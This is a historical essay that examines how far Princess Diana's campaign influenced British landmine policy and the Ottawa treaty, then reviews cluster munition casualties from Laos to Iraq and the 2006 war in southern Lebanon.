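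Ministers used this policy to deny any disagreement. Hansard's *Land Mines* records that Liam Fox, another Foreign Office minister, told MPs that Diana's statement was "entirely in line" with it. On 12 February 1997, according to Hansard (1997), Davis quoted a radio interview in which Mike Whitlam, the head of the British Red Cross and leader of the delegation to Angola, said he was not aware that the Red Cross was out of step with the government. The Red Cross had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with ministers, but Whitlam was right about what they had announced. Davis also told the House that the "noble Lord involved" did not recognise the words reported in the press, and that he believed him.

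Rutherford gives a different account, in which Diana called on the British government to ban mines and Davis announced several months after her trip that Britain would support a ban. Rutherford also writes that, before the trip, Davis had said supporting a ban would sacrifice the armed forces' effectiveness "on the altar of political correctness". According to Hansard, however, Davis had announced support for a worldwide ban nine months before the trip. A few months after it he was out of office, because the Conservatives lost the election of 1 May 1997. The quotation does not appear in Davis's answers of April 1996 or February 1997, and Rutherford's source for the passage is a newspaper report from June 1997. Davis may still have said it about a different proposal, that Britain should give up its mines without waiting for other countries.

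The two sides' disagreement was over that proposal. Fox argued that civilians would be no safer if Britain alone gave up its mines, and Davis wanted to put pressure on the countries that exported or misused them. He therefore preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, to which the large military powers belonged. In January 1997 Britain presented proposals there for eliminating mines, starting with a universal export ban by September, according to the G8 Research Centre. However, any one member could block the conference, so a government could sincerely support a worldwide ban there and still keep its own mines for decades. Rutherford reports that in 1997 Mexico stopped the conference from even putting mines on its agenda.

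Davis said that Britain would support the Ottawa Process if it achieved more with "the countries of concern", meaning large producers and exporters and irresponsible users. Russia, China and the United States stayed out of the treaty, so a re-elected Conservative government applying that test could easily have stayed out too.

### Press coverage and opinion polls

Rutherford writes that the visit created more publicity about British mine policy than ever before. This is plausible, since the dispute was on the front pages and Davis told MPs that he was pleased by the coverage, but Rutherford does not count articles or broadcasts. He does cite a 1999 study of media coverage of mines by Richard Price and Daniel Hope. They found that journalists rarely reported mine incidents before the campaign became prominent, and afterwards increasingly treated them as news that deserved political attention.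 This comparison covers the whole campaign, not just Diana's visit. The ICBL began its work in 1992, so an increase in coverage after that could owe as much to the failed review of the CCW or the generals' letter as to Diana.

Opinion polls provide a better baseline, because Gallup International surveyed people in 21 countries in spring 1996, before Diana's visit. Majorities in all 21 countries supported a ban, so the visit cannot have created them. Support was highest in Denmark (92 percent) and Spain (91 percent), and lowest in the United States (60 percent) and Japan (58 percent).

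Rutherford quotes Gallup as asking whether people would favour "your country signing the landmine ban treaty", but no such treaty existed in spring 1996, and nobody had proposed negotiating one outside the CCW until its review was ending. His reference gives the poll's title as a question about banning the *use* of mines, so he may have been paraphrasing, or Gallup may have asked about a hypothetical treaty. The figures probably measure general disapproval of mines, since the question as quoted did not mention any military disadvantage that might make people hesitate to support a ban. In Russia 83 percent were in favour and in India 82 percent, but neither government signed the 1997 treaty.

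In February 1997 the Labour MP Harry Cohen told the Commons about another poll, in which 90 percent of respondents agreed with Diana that there should be a worldwide ban. Cohen used this against the government, but the government also said it wanted a worldwide ban, so a respondent could have agreed with both Diana and Davis. The poll also seems to have named Diana, whose popularity could have raised the result. Neither poll measured how many people wanted Britain to act first, or how many would have changed their vote over the issue.

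Diana probably changed how much people cared, which these polls did not measure. Robin Cook, the Labour foreign secretary from May 1997, later told MPs that they would all know from their postbags how far she had brought home the human cost of mines to their constituents. He was paying tribute to her, but MPs could check the remark against their own letters. Many letters can influence a politician more than a poll can, because the people who write have shown that they care.

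### The announcement of 21 May 1997

Britain gave up anti-personnel mines in stages, and at the time people described more than one of them as a ban.

| Date | Decision | Use still open to British forces |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 1996 | The Conservative government supports a worldwide ban, stops all exports and plans to destroy almost half the stock | Existing mines in exceptional circumstances, if ministers approve |
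| 21 May 1997 | The Labour government bans trade and manufacture, enters the Ottawa negotiations and promises to destroy all stocks by 2005 | None under a moratorium, except in exceptional cases that ministers report to Parliament |
| 4 December 1997 | Britain signs the Mine Ban Treaty | As before |
| Summer 1998 | The government removes the exception, and Britain ratifies the treaty on 31 July | None |

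Labour had committed itself to most of the May policy before taking office. Its 1997 election manifesto, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, promised to ban the import, export, transfer and manufacture of all anti-personnel mines and to introduce an immediate moratorium on their use. Although the manifesto came out after the Angola visit, Conservative MPs were already complaining in January that Diana was siding with Labour's demands, so the demands cannot have been her idea. Labour did use her support to press for a ban. In the exchange with Fox in Hansard, Labour spokesman George Foulkes asked when ministers would agree to a complete ban, which he said Diana and most of the public also wanted.

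Cook and the defence secretary, George Robertson, announced the new policy three weeks after the election. In the full text, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *New UK Landmines Policy* (1997), Cook said that the policy honoured an election pledge. He told Parliament the same that day, according to Hansard's *Land Mines*, and neither text mentions Diana. Cook also said that three people lost their lives or a limb every hour, or about 26,000 a year, the higher of the campaign's usual figures.

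The manifesto had promised an immediate, unqualified moratorium, but the May announcement, four months after the Huambo photographs, included an exception. Ministers could suspend the moratorium, reporting the decision to Parliament, if the lack of mines would jeopardise the security of British forces in a specific operation. The Independent reported that the exception followed pressure from the heads of the armed services. In July a Labour MP, Helen Jones, asked Robertson on behalf of constituents who had written to her to confine the exception largely to cases where British troops' lives were at risk, and he agreed (Hansard, 1997).

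Michael Howard, the Conservatives' foreign affairs spokesman, later argued that the two parties' policies had been "virtually indistinguishable". He quoted Paul Bowers and Tom Dodd, who had written in a defence journal that Labour's policy was in essence not very different from the one the Conservatives had reached in April 1996. Until a treaty took effect, both governments banned exports and allowed use only in exceptional circumstances, so Howard had a point about the rules for an actual war.

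The policies differed much more in what would happen if other countries did nothing. The Conservatives would have given up all British mines only after a worldwide ban or once they had found an alternative weapon, and they intended to buy new, self-destructing mines in the meantime. Labour set a date of 2005 regardless of what other countries did, and its ban on manufacture and import meant the old mines could not be replaced. It also sent negotiators to the Ottawa Process to write a treaty. In *Britain's new approach to the world*, his speech to Labour's conference that October, Cook (1997) said that he flew to Paris and Bonn in his first week in office and got French and German agreement to work together on a ban.

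The change of government therefore explains the change of policy in May better than Diana does, and the public statements of the time attribute the decision to the election. McGrath is right that Britain declared its moratorium after Diana joined the campaign, and MAG's article concedes that the election helped. Diana's publicity may have made the pledge more prominent in the manifesto or discouraged ministers from delaying action on it, and Blair's officials may have records that would show whether it did.

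### The speech of 12 June

Three weeks after the announcement, Diana gave the main speech at a London seminar hosted by MAG and the Landmine Survivors Network, an American organisation with which Rutherford was associated. When Rutherford credits charities and Diana with changing British policy, he is therefore partly judging his colleagues' work. McGrath says he helped her write the speech, which survives as Diana Spencer's *Responding to Landmines* (1997).

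Diana began her speech by explaining that mine casualties attracted little notice because mines kill and wound people one at a time, after the war is over, in countries her audience seldom heard about, and nobody reports it. She then gave the ICRC's figures for the total, about 800 deaths and another 1,200 injuries a month. The connection between the single victim and the total is the most effective part of the speech, because it showed listeners how they could have missed a problem of that size.

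Diana talked about typical mine victims, such as a grandmother gathering firewood, a child sent for water, or a refugee trying to clear his own land, but named no one whom a mine had injured. She refused to describe the injuries because "it turns too many people away from the subject". The only victims she named were Chris Howes and Houn Hourth, two members of a MAG clearance team whom the Khmer Rouge had kidnapped in Cambodia. Her audience had already seen the photographs from Angola, so she did not need to describe individual suffering.

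Some of her other figures were weaker. She said Angola had 15 million mines, the top of the usual range, and repeated the worldwide total of 110 million, though with the words "there are said to be". She also said that one Angolan in 334 was an amputee and that this was the highest rate in the world, but the well-known figure for Cambodia was higher, at one in 236. Her rate would have meant about 30,000 amputees in Angola, more than three times as many as the ICRC had fitted with limbs. Nobody seems to have made an issue of these numbers.

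Diana insisted that she was "not a political figure" and that her interests were humanitarian. But she also said that one of her aims in Angola had been to help the Red Cross and others secure an international ban, and only governments can make one. The word "humanitarian" was useful to her because it answered the MPs who had accused her of taking sides. Rutherford thinks it was useful to the whole campaign. Once people saw mines as a humanitarian problem, aid workers and churches could speak about them with as much authority as generals. (The online text of the speech has her wanting to "play down my part" in working towards a ban. Rutherford, quoting a newspaper report, has "play my part", which makes far more sense.)

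The second half of the speech dealt more with the mines already in the ground than with the ban. Diana said that even if the world banned mines the next day, people in poor countries would go on losing their lives and limbs to them. She asked for faster clearance, more help for the injured and more aid. A British government of either party could agree to these requests without overruling its generals, and they suited MAG, which depended on donations for its clearance work. According to Cook, Labour later doubled annual spending on clearance, although Conservative MPs had also been asking for that in February.

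### Oslo and Ottawa

Diana died in a car crash in Paris on 31 August 1997. Within hours Heslop was flying to Huambo with a group of journalists, and television stations around the world were replaying the pictures of her in the minefield. The diplomatic conference that was to complete the treaty opened in Oslo on 1 September, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017). At the opening session Norway's prime minister said the treaty should bear her name.

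The United States had kept out of the negotiations until then. In 1994 Clinton had been the first leader to speak to the United Nations about the need for a ban, but by 1997 his government wanted a treaty that would leave its own plans intact. Its delegation arrived with five demands, which the other delegations had to accept or refuse as a package. Rutherford lists an exception for mines in Korea, a later date for the treaty to take effect, a change in the definition of an anti-personnel mine, stricter verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. Stricter verification would have strengthened the treaty, but the other four demands would have weakened it, at least in its effect on a state that wanted to keep its mines longer.

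The dispute over the definition concerned what the Americans called mixed systems, which scatter anti-tank mines together with smaller anti-personnel mines that protect them. The Clinton administration had tried in 1997 to reclassify the small mines as submunitions or as antihandling devices, which stop anyone from lifting an anti-tank mine. Howard later asked British ministers to confirm his reading of the treaty. He understood that states could keep an anti-tank mine with an anti-personnel mine attached to it, but not the American Gator system, because its small mines lie separately on the ground.

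Casualty data could not decide whether the United States should get the exceptions it wanted. Rutherford, who supported the ban, accepts that mines scattered from the air had caused few of the known injuries, since people had laid most of the world's mines by hand. The argument for consistency prevailed. Senator Patrick Leahy said during the conference that a treaty that works by stigmatising a weapon could not have different standards for different nations. If the richest army kept its mines because they were safer, every other army could claim a special need too. The ICBL rejected the US demands mainly because of the mixed systems, and the other governments did not accept the demands. Canada and its partners had kept the negotiations away from forums that worked by consensus, so the United States could not block the result. Clinton later said that his government had "implored" the conference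 for the exceptions it needed.

Cook told his party conference on 2 October that the delegates had approved the treaty two weeks earlier. They had taken less than three weeks to agree on it. Under Article 1, each member undertakes never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else to do so. Members must also help with clearance and the care of victims.

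There is little evidence that Diana's death brought this about, although the delegates met while she was being widely mourned. The sponsoring governments had assembled their text before Oslo, and Axworthy had asked for a treaty without exceptions eleven months earlier. The American delegation, which had the most reason to feel the pressure of public grief, held to its demands and went home without signing. No account of the conference identifies a government that dropped an objection because of her. Grief may have made it more embarrassing to ask for exceptions, and the US defence secretary, William Cohen, complained in September that coverage of the talks had made his country seem to blame. But that coverage might have been equally hostile if she had lived.

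If Diana influenced the outcome, she more likely did so through Britain. Rutherford argues that Britain's switch isolated the United States, which had relied on having an ally with a similar policy and became the only NATO member besides Turkey that refused to sign. This part of his account is convincing. But her death in August cannot explain a switch made in May, and Labour would probably have made it without her.

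The signing conference took place in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Sources give the number of signatories as 121, 122 or 123. *Banning Landmines* (1999), from the campaign's own Landmine Monitor, counts 135 states that had joined by the end of March 1999, 13 of them since the conference, which leaves 122. Between Oslo and Ottawa, the ICBL and Jody Williams had won the Nobel Peace Prize, which brought more publicity, and its effect is impossible to separate from that of Diana's death.

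Many governments seem to have considered their own security when deciding whether to sign. Rutherford found that 71 percent of states in the Middle East opposed the treaty, compared with less than 7 percent in the Americas, where there was much less danger of war. The pictures from Huambo, seen around the world, did not persuade governments that expected to need their mines. The other signatures still had value, since Angola's neighbours and most of NATO gave up weapons that their armies had used or planned to use.

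### Ratification in Britain, 1998

The treaty would become binding only after 40 states had ratified it, and Britain needed a new law before it could ratify. On 10 July 1998 the Commons debated a bill that made it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, for British citizens to use, make, possess or export anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. According to Hansard's *Landmines Bill* (1998), Cook told MPs that about 60 million mines lay scattered in 70 countries. Diana had used a figure almost twice as high a year earlier. The lower estimate made no visible difference to the argument, and Howard, who opposed much else in Cook's speech, did not question it.

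The argument was mostly about clause 5, which protected British soldiers from prosecution for taking part in joint operations where an ally that had not signed the treaty, in practice the United States, deployed mines. Cook said that without it, an officer who heard at a NATO planning meeting that American forces might bring mines would have to leave the room or risk prison. Howard replied that the treaty forbids its members to assist anyone "in any way" and that the clause let British troops do everything short of laying the mines themselves. Cook defended the clause by saying that Canada had adopted a similar provision. The United States had failed in Oslo to get an exception for its own forces, but its allies then wrote a narrower one into their own laws so that they could keep fighting beside it.

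The Irish Times' *Total landmine ban comes into force as Diana tribute* reported that in the same summer Robertson turned the moratorium into a total ban by dropping the clause on exceptional circumstances, the last exception for British forces. Robertson said the armed forces now considered mines neither morally correct nor militarily useful. Fourteen months earlier, the service chiefs had insisted on keeping the option. The newspaper described the change as a tribute to Diana and noted that the government had met its target of having a ban in place by the first anniversary of her death. Britain ratified the treaty on 31 July, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *United Kingdom*.

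This is the best-documented effect of her death on any government's decision, but it was modest. Britain had signed in December, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, after which British forces could not have used mines anyway. Without the anniversary, the exception might have lasted about seven months longer. The government had been in no hurry before that. Howard complained that it had done nothing by February and that officials did not send instructions to the lawyers drafting the bill until 9 June, after which the Commons had to pass it in a single day. Cook said the rush was because Britain wanted to be among the first 40 countries to ratify, so the anniversary was not the only deadline.

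Heslop believes Blair, who wanted to be popular, would have been "a very brave man" not to ratify after the public mourning. That is probably true, although Labour had promised to ban mines before Diana died, and the Conservatives had told the government in February that they would not obstruct the bill. Heslop also thinks her death harmed the cause, because for almost twenty years other celebrities were reluctant to speak for it after people accused those who tried of stealing her glory.

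## Cluster munition casualties that led to no treaty, 1964 to 2005

In the spring of 1999, less than a year after Britain ratified the Mine Ban Treaty, NATO aircraft dropped almost 1,400 cluster bombs on Kosovo, many of them British-designed. Most NATO members had by then renounced mines because of the harm they do to civilians after a war, but had made no such promise about submunitions.

Submunitions had been killing and injuring civilians in wars since the 1960s without leading to a ban. If casualties alone could produce a treaty, one of these wars should have done so. Comparing them with the 2006 war in southern Lebanon helps to establish how much that war could have contributed to the eventual ban.

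### Laos and Vietnam

The heaviest use of cluster munitions anywhere was the American bombing of Indochina between 1964 and 1973. Boddington and Chanthavongsa's *National Survey of UXO Victims and Accidents Phase 1*, a report for the Lao government on unexploded ordnance (UXO), puts the total ordnance dropped on Laos at 2.1 million tons, or almost nine-tenths of a ton per inhabitant. Vietnam received twice as much but had about 17 times as many people. Records that the United States released in 1996 list some 250 million submunitions dropped on Laos, and later disclosures suggest the true number was higher. Lao officials assume about 30 percent failed, which would have left roughly 80 million duds.

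Some evidence of the harm was public during the war. In May 1970 a US Senate subcommittee held hearings on civilian casualties in Laos and Cambodia, according to a Clemson University bibliography. In 1972 the American writer Fred Branfman published a book of Lao villagers' own accounts of the bombing, which the Zinn Education Project introduces in *Voices from the Plain of Jars*. About 1981, long after the bombing had stopped, Mennonite aid workers visited Xieng Khouang, one of the worst-affected provinces. According to Civilian Public Service's *Report of visit to Xieng Khouang Province*, bombs and mines had killed 267 civilians there and seriously injured 343 since 1973. In the year of the visit there were 42 casualties, or 40 for every 100,000 people.

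National figures took much longer to compile. In 1997 the Belgian branch of the charity Handicap International surveyed areas with about half the population and found 10,649 victims since the war. In 2008 Lao officials visited 9,066 of the country's 9,583 villages and recorded 50,136 casualties, about 30,000 from the war years and 20,000 from later. They had expected 12,000 to 15,000 and budgeted for at most 30,000. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA Lao PDR Factsheet 2026* (2026), which cites the national strategy, wrongly dates all 50,000 casualties to the years after the war.

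The survey also covered every kind of explosive. Pizzino, Hundessa and colleagues (2018), in *Population trends related to injury from explosive munitions in Lao PDR (1964–2008)*, reanalysed 44,874 of the records and found that informants had attributed 7,163 casualties (16 percent) to submunitions and 8,405 (19 percent) to mines. The device was unknown or classed as miscellaneous for almost a quarter of the casualties, so the true number for submunitions is probably higher. Nearly half of all the casualties were soldiers.

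Vietnam has no comparable breakdown. More generally, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2010* concluded that there were no comprehensive, reliable statistics on cluster munition casualties, and that casualties among both soldiers and civilians had been massively underreported.

In 1974, thirteen states proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster warheads that work by ejecting "a great number of small calibred-fragments or pellets", according to Maslen's *Explosive Remnants of War* (2000), a study for the ICRC. The sponsors included Norway and Switzerland, as well as Lebanon and Yugoslavia, where other states later used cluster munitions. The proposal was about the wounds that fragments cause and did not mention duds. It failed, as did the other attempts of the 1970s to ban particular weapons.

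### Lebanon, 1982

Israel used cluster munitions in Syria in 1973 and in Lebanon in 1978 and 1982. Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions* reports that the United States had supplied some of them and restricted their use, with little apparent effect. After the civilian casualties of 1982, the United States suspended all cluster munition transfers to Israel.

Casualties in 1982 prompted the United States to suspend cluster munition transfers to Israel without waiting for a count, and Human Rights Watch gives no figure for that year's dead and injured. The suspension bound only the United States, which lifted it in 1988. By 2002 Israel's state arms company had made more than 60 million submunitions of a single type, the M85. Israeli reservists told Human Rights Watch that before the 2006 war their army also had about 18,000 American rockets, which would have held 11.6 million submunitions.

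### Kosovo, 1999

The ICRC chose Kosovo for its first detailed study of submunitions because its staff could travel throughout the province, although other places were worse affected. NATO told the United Nations that it had aimed 1,392 cluster bombs, containing 289,536 submunitions, at 333 sites, though clearance teams found many duds a kilometre or more from the reported position. ICRC staff collected casualty reports from villages and hospitals, and the UN combined them with information from other organisations in one database.

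Between June 1999 and May 2000 the database recorded 492 casualties, or 31 for every 100,000 people. Anti-personnel mines caused 176 and submunitions 151, while the cause of 108 was unknown. Submunitions killed one in three of their victims (50 people), compared with one in eight for mines (22 people). Submunition victims were also 4.9 times as likely as mine victims to be under 14, although this estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 10.3).

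Maslen's conclusion that submunition incidents "usually" hurt several people goes too far. The average was 1.76 casualties per incident, so most incidents must have involved only one or two.

The Kosovo data also cast doubt on the Lao figures. Kosovo recorded one casualty for about every 1,900 submunitions dropped, in a single year and counting only people hurt after the war, while Laos recorded one for every 35,000 over more than four decades. Laos was thinly populated, but the gap is so wide that many Lao casualties must be missing from the records or listed under other causes.

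Two British Gurkhas and two civilians were killed in June 1999 while the soldiers were clearing submunitions from a village school in Kosovo. The Gurkhas were NATO's first fatalities there, according to Democracy Now!'s *War and Peace Report–Kosovo and Land Mines*.

Human Rights Watch called for a worldwide moratorium on cluster bombs that December. In September 2000 the ICRC also asked states to stop using them until they had agreed on rules for their use and clearance, as the Los Angeles Times' *Red Cross Seeks Suspension in the Use of Cluster Bombs* reported. It also proposed banning cluster bomb strikes on military targets in populated areas, making users responsible for clearing their duds, and fitting submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms.

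### Afghanistan and Iraq, 2001 to 2003

American forces used cluster munitions in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002. Mariner (2003), in *Ticking Time Bombs in Iraq*, reports that civilian casualties in the Gulf War, Kosovo and Afghanistan led human rights groups to press the Pentagon not to use the weapon in populated areas in its next war.

The air force seems to have listened. In April 2003 General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that only 26 of about 1,500 cluster munitions used in Iraq had hit targets within 1,500 feet of civilian neighbourhoods, and that there was one recorded case of harm to civilians. But Iraq Body Count pointed out in *How many civilians were killed by cluster bombs?* that Myers had left out the weapons fired from the ground. By early May the group had evidence of at least 200 civilian deaths (*The Pentagon says 1*, 2003). In October the US military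 put its total at 10,782 cluster munitions, and Britain reported firing another 2,100 from the ground.

Human Rights Watch researchers spent five weeks in ten Iraqi cities, where they interviewed more than 200 people and collected hospital records. The worst attack described in Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War* hit Nadir, a poor district of al-Hilla, on 31 March. Local elders counted 38 dead and 156 injured, and the city's hospital treated 109 injured people from the district that day. Human Rights Watch's *U.S.: Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003) reported that, overall, nearly 2 million submunitions had killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. The Irish Times' *Wartime conduct of both sides in Iraq criticised in report* notes that the researchers set out to examine military tactics, not to count casualties, so 1,000 is best read as a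 minimum.

| Case | Scale of use | Casualty evidence | Who gathered it | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos, 1964–73 | About 250 million submunitions, from incomplete records | 7,163 attributed to submunitions up to 2008 | Aid groups; Lao officials in 2008 | 13 states proposed a partial ban in 1974 |
| Vietnam, 1964–73 | 4.1 million tons of all ordnance; submunitions – | – | US Senate subcommittee (testimony) | The same proposal |
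| Lebanon, 1982 | – | – | – | The US suspended transfers to Israel until 1988 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 289,536 submunitions | 151 in the first year after the war | ICRC and UN | Talks on clearance, leading to the 2003 protocol |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | – | – | – | US aircraft mostly avoided populated areas in Iraq |
| Iraq, 2003 | Nearly 2 million submunitions | More than 1,000 civilians, mostly during attacks | Human Rights Watch, from hospitals and witnesses | The US Army worked on more accurate rockets |

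(A dash marks a missing figure or record. The casualty figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and the Lao total includes soldiers.)

### Why no ban followed

Late and inaccessible data can explain part of the inaction over Laos. The bombing records stayed closed for more than 20 years, and the full survey took place in 2008, after governments had negotiated a ban. Laos was absent from the early debate but later campaigned hard, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which campaigners produce, calls Laos's support crucial to the 2008 treaty. But lack of data cannot explain the inaction after 1999. The ICRC published its Kosovo figures within months of collecting them, and Human Rights Watch reported on Iraq in the year of the invasion.

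As an explanation for the lack of a treaty, campaigners' preoccupation with mines fits the early 1990s best. After the Gulf War of 1991, the groups best placed to protest about submunitions were about to launch the ICBL. The explanation doesn't fit the years after Kosovo, when the same organisations quickly took up the issue of submunitions. In March 2002 Landmine Action, a British mine charity, published a global study of unexploded ordnance. It called for a law requiring users to clear up their unexploded ordnance and for a moratorium on using and selling cluster bombs, according to a news story reposted by Indymedia UK (2002).

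However, none of these groups was yet leading a campaign for a complete ban. The ICRC wanted restrictions and a suspension, and Human Rights Watch blamed the Iraqi casualties on "misguided military tactics". Their caution may have been realistic, but it let governments respond to the evidence by changing how they used the weapon.

Many of the governments that had led the way on mines also had cluster munitions. Swissinfo's *Cluster bombs threaten Lebanese future* reproduces the campaign's later list of users, which includes Britain, France and the Netherlands, all members of the Mine Ban Treaty. Companies in Germany and Switzerland produced or assembled M85 submunitions under Israeli licence, and Norway had a stockpile. In 1996 Canada could invite a group of states that had already turned against mines, but no similar group existed for cluster munitions until 2006. This is the most convincing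 explanation for the lack of a treaty in the years after Kosovo, though governments could remove the obstacle, and Switzerland, for one, agreed to the ban in 2008.

Better fuzes offered these governments a way to keep the weapon. In 1983 the UN General Assembly had endorsed the idea of munitions that make themselves harmless. In 1994 an informal paper by an Australian official suggested that the CCW require self-destruct mechanisms in all submunitions. The CCW's members did not adopt this at their review, but the ICRC repeated the recommendation after Kosovo. In 2003 the British army fired shells with self-destructing M85s in Iraq. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova 2018) cites an American newspaper headline from that year announcing the debut of a "civilian friendly" cluster bomb. After 2006, it became a central dispute whether the mechanisms worked as well in war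 as in tests.

*The Humanitarian Impact of Cluster Munitions* (2008), by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argues that even a 1 percent failure rate would leave hundreds of thousands of duds when armies use millions of submunitions. That estimate is too high for Iraq, where 1 percent of 2 million would be 20,000, and too low for Laos, where it would be 2.5 million. The Iraqi evidence suggests a more basic objection to relying on better fuzes. Most of the casualties that Human Rights Watch documented in the cities happened during the attacks, when the submunitions worked as designed, so a better fuze would not have saved the people of Nadir.

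Cluster munitions harmed civilians in Iraq even when officers tried to follow the law. The US Third Infantry Division's artillery had a list of 12,700 sites it could not fire on without an override, and the division took 16 lawyers to Iraq, one of whom reviewed 512 missions. But when Iraqi guns fired first, the division could fire back based on a radar fix alone, and radar cannot detect civilians. The lawyer tried to limit such strikes to the night, "hoping kids were hunkered down". British gunners needed an observer to confirm that no civilians were present, but their shells still injured nine members of one family in Basra. Human Rights Watch concluded that armies should not use the weapon in populated areas. The same facts support a ban, because careful review of each strike had not prevented the harm.

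The remaining explanation is the CCW, which was the obvious forum until 1997 even though it required consensus. After that, governments knew they could negotiate elsewhere because many had just done so. The CCW therefore explains why they got a weak agreement in 2003 better than why they waited so long to leave it.

### The protocol of 2003

On 28 November 2003 the CCW's members adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war. These are shells, bombs, grenades, submunitions and other explosives that failed to go off or that an army abandoned. The protocol excludes mines because Protocol II already covers them.

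Under the protocol, whoever controls the land after a war must clear it. An army that fired the weapons and has since left must help where feasible, with money, equipment or experts. Armies must also record what they fire and where, as far as practicable, and share this information with the organisations clearing the land. If the protocol had applied in 1999, it would have supported the ICRC's demands in Kosovo for better information and for help from those who had dropped the bombs.

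The protocol contains much less than the ICRC had asked for. It neither bans the use of cluster munitions in populated areas nor suspends their use, and its measures to make munitions more reliable are voluntary. Because the main duties apply only to future remnants, Laos gained little more than a right to ask for help. The protocol also does nothing for people hit by submunitions during an attack. Human Rights Watch published its main report on Iraq two weeks after the negotiators had finished.

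The protocol established that a state has some responsibility for its unexploded weapons on another country's land. Campaigners could present this as a beginning, and governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions could say they had dealt with the problem. The protocol took effect only in November 2006, so it bound no state during the war in Lebanon that summer, and Israel had still not ratified it in early 2008.

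### The groundwork before July 2006

Campaign groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003, the same month the CCW's members adopted the protocol. It brought together organisations that had worked on mines, including Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action, so it started with diplomatic contacts and experience of a successful negotiation, both of which the campaigners of the 1970s had lacked.

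Belgium banned cluster munitions in February 2006. Because it belonged to NATO, other members could no longer claim that the alliance required them to keep the weapon. Norway, also a member, declared its moratorium in June, even though its own stock had shown a failure rate of only about 2 percent in tests the previous autumn. Neither decision restricted the largest users and producers, and no government had yet offered to host treaty negotiations when the war in Lebanon began on 12 July.

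## Southern Lebanon and the cluster munition treaty, 2006 to 2008

The war between Israel and Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement and political party, began on 12 July 2006, when Hezbollah fighters ambushed an Israeli border patrol, killing three soldiers and capturing two. It lasted 34 days. Hezbollah fired 3,970 rockets at Israel, some carrying submunitions. Israel used cluster munitions on a much larger scale, though only sporadically in the first two weeks. A cluster strike on the village of Blida on 19 July killed a woman in her home and wounded 12 people sheltering in the basement.

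On 11 August the UN Security Council called for an end to the fighting, and a ceasefire took effect at 8 a.m. on 14 August. UN officials estimated that Israel fired 90 percent of its cluster munitions in the last 72 hours of the war. Late in the afternoon on 13 August, a strike scattered submunitions over the hospital in Tebnine, which held about 375 patients, staff and people seeking refuge. According to Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Harm*, the submunitions injured nobody there, but duds covered the roof and surrounding streets, and the people inside could not leave until a bulldozer cleared a path the next day.

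Most residents of the south had fled by then. They began driving home within hours of the ceasefire, against the Israeli army's advice, because they had houses to repair and crops to harvest. The duds were small, and many people did not recognize them.

### The estimate of 4 million

The commonly cited figure of 4 million submunitions is the top of a range. The UN Mine Action Coordination Centre in Tyre, which managed clearance in the region, estimated between 2.6 and 4 million. Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* explains the calculation. The centre started from a press report that Israel had fired 160,000 artillery shells and assumed that 10 to 20 percent of them were cluster shells with 88 submunitions each, which gives 1.4 to 2.8 million. It then added nearly 1.2 million for 1,800 rockets with 644 submunitions each, using a rocket count that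 Israeli soldiers had given to the newspaper *Haaretz*. It left out bombs dropped from aircraft because it did not know how many there were. Reservists later told Human Rights Watch about another 1,000 rockets, which would raise the range to between 3.2 and 4.6 million.

The whole width of the range comes from the share of cluster shells, which was a guess. The centre's figure of up to 1 million duds depends on the same guess. Chris Clark, the former British soldier who ran the centre, projected that 25 percent of the submunitions had failed, based on the number of duds that clearance teams found at the strike sites. One million is also 25 percent of 4 million, so it is not independent evidence for that rate. If Israel fired only 2.6 million submunitions, the same rate would leave 650,000 duds.

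By mid-April 2007 clearance teams had found and destroyed more than 144,000 duds. This is far below a million, but it omits the many duds that Hezbollah and local people removed in the first weeks without keeping records. Israel disputed Clark's dud rate and put it at under 10 percent. Even 10 percent of 4 million submunitions would be 400,000 duds, more than the number of submunitions NATO dropped on Kosovo.

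Rockets carry so many submunitions that even a modest failure rate leaves many unexploded. Each American M26 rocket holds 644 M77 submunitions, so a launcher loaded with two pods of six rockets releases 7,728. The commander of one Israeli launcher said it fired 360 rockets in 24 hours.

| Failure rate | Who gave it | Duds from 12 rockets | Duds from 360 rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | The manufacturer | 386 | 11,592 |
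| 15% | Israeli army training | 1,159 | 34,776 |
| 25% | UN centre, average for all types | 1,932 | 57,960 |

Soldiers told Human Rights Watch that their instructors taught them to ignore the manufacturer's figure and assume a dud rate of 15 percent. The army therefore knew the official rate was too low, at least for this rocket.

Several factors may have caused so many submunitions to fail. Some of the aircraft bombs had warranties that expired in the mid-1970s. Soft farmland and dense trees may have cushioned the impact that was supposed to set off the bomblets. *Haaretz* also reported that the army had fired rockets from too close, at under 15 kilometres. This explains less than it seems to, because the US Army expects a marked rise in duds below 10 kilometres, and a reservist recalled minimum ranges of 13 to 15.

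### Recording strikes and victims

The UN centre was already in Tyre because of minefields from earlier wars, so it had staff, maps and a database when the ceasefire began. Clark and his deputy, Tekimiti Gilbert, sent small teams through the villages with GPS devices to record the location of every submunition they saw. A night shift entered the locations into the database, and staff could then work out the centre of each strike. Clearance teams searched outwards from the centre until they had gone about 50 metres without finding another trace.

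This method had worked in Kosovo, but the strikes in Lebanon were so dense that their outlines overlapped. Villagers had also disturbed the evidence by stacking duds in fruit boxes beside the road, and some farmers had paid Palestinian labourers to clear their fields. Borrie, who interviewed the centre's staff, reports that some residents picked up submunitions and tried to hand them to Gilbert.

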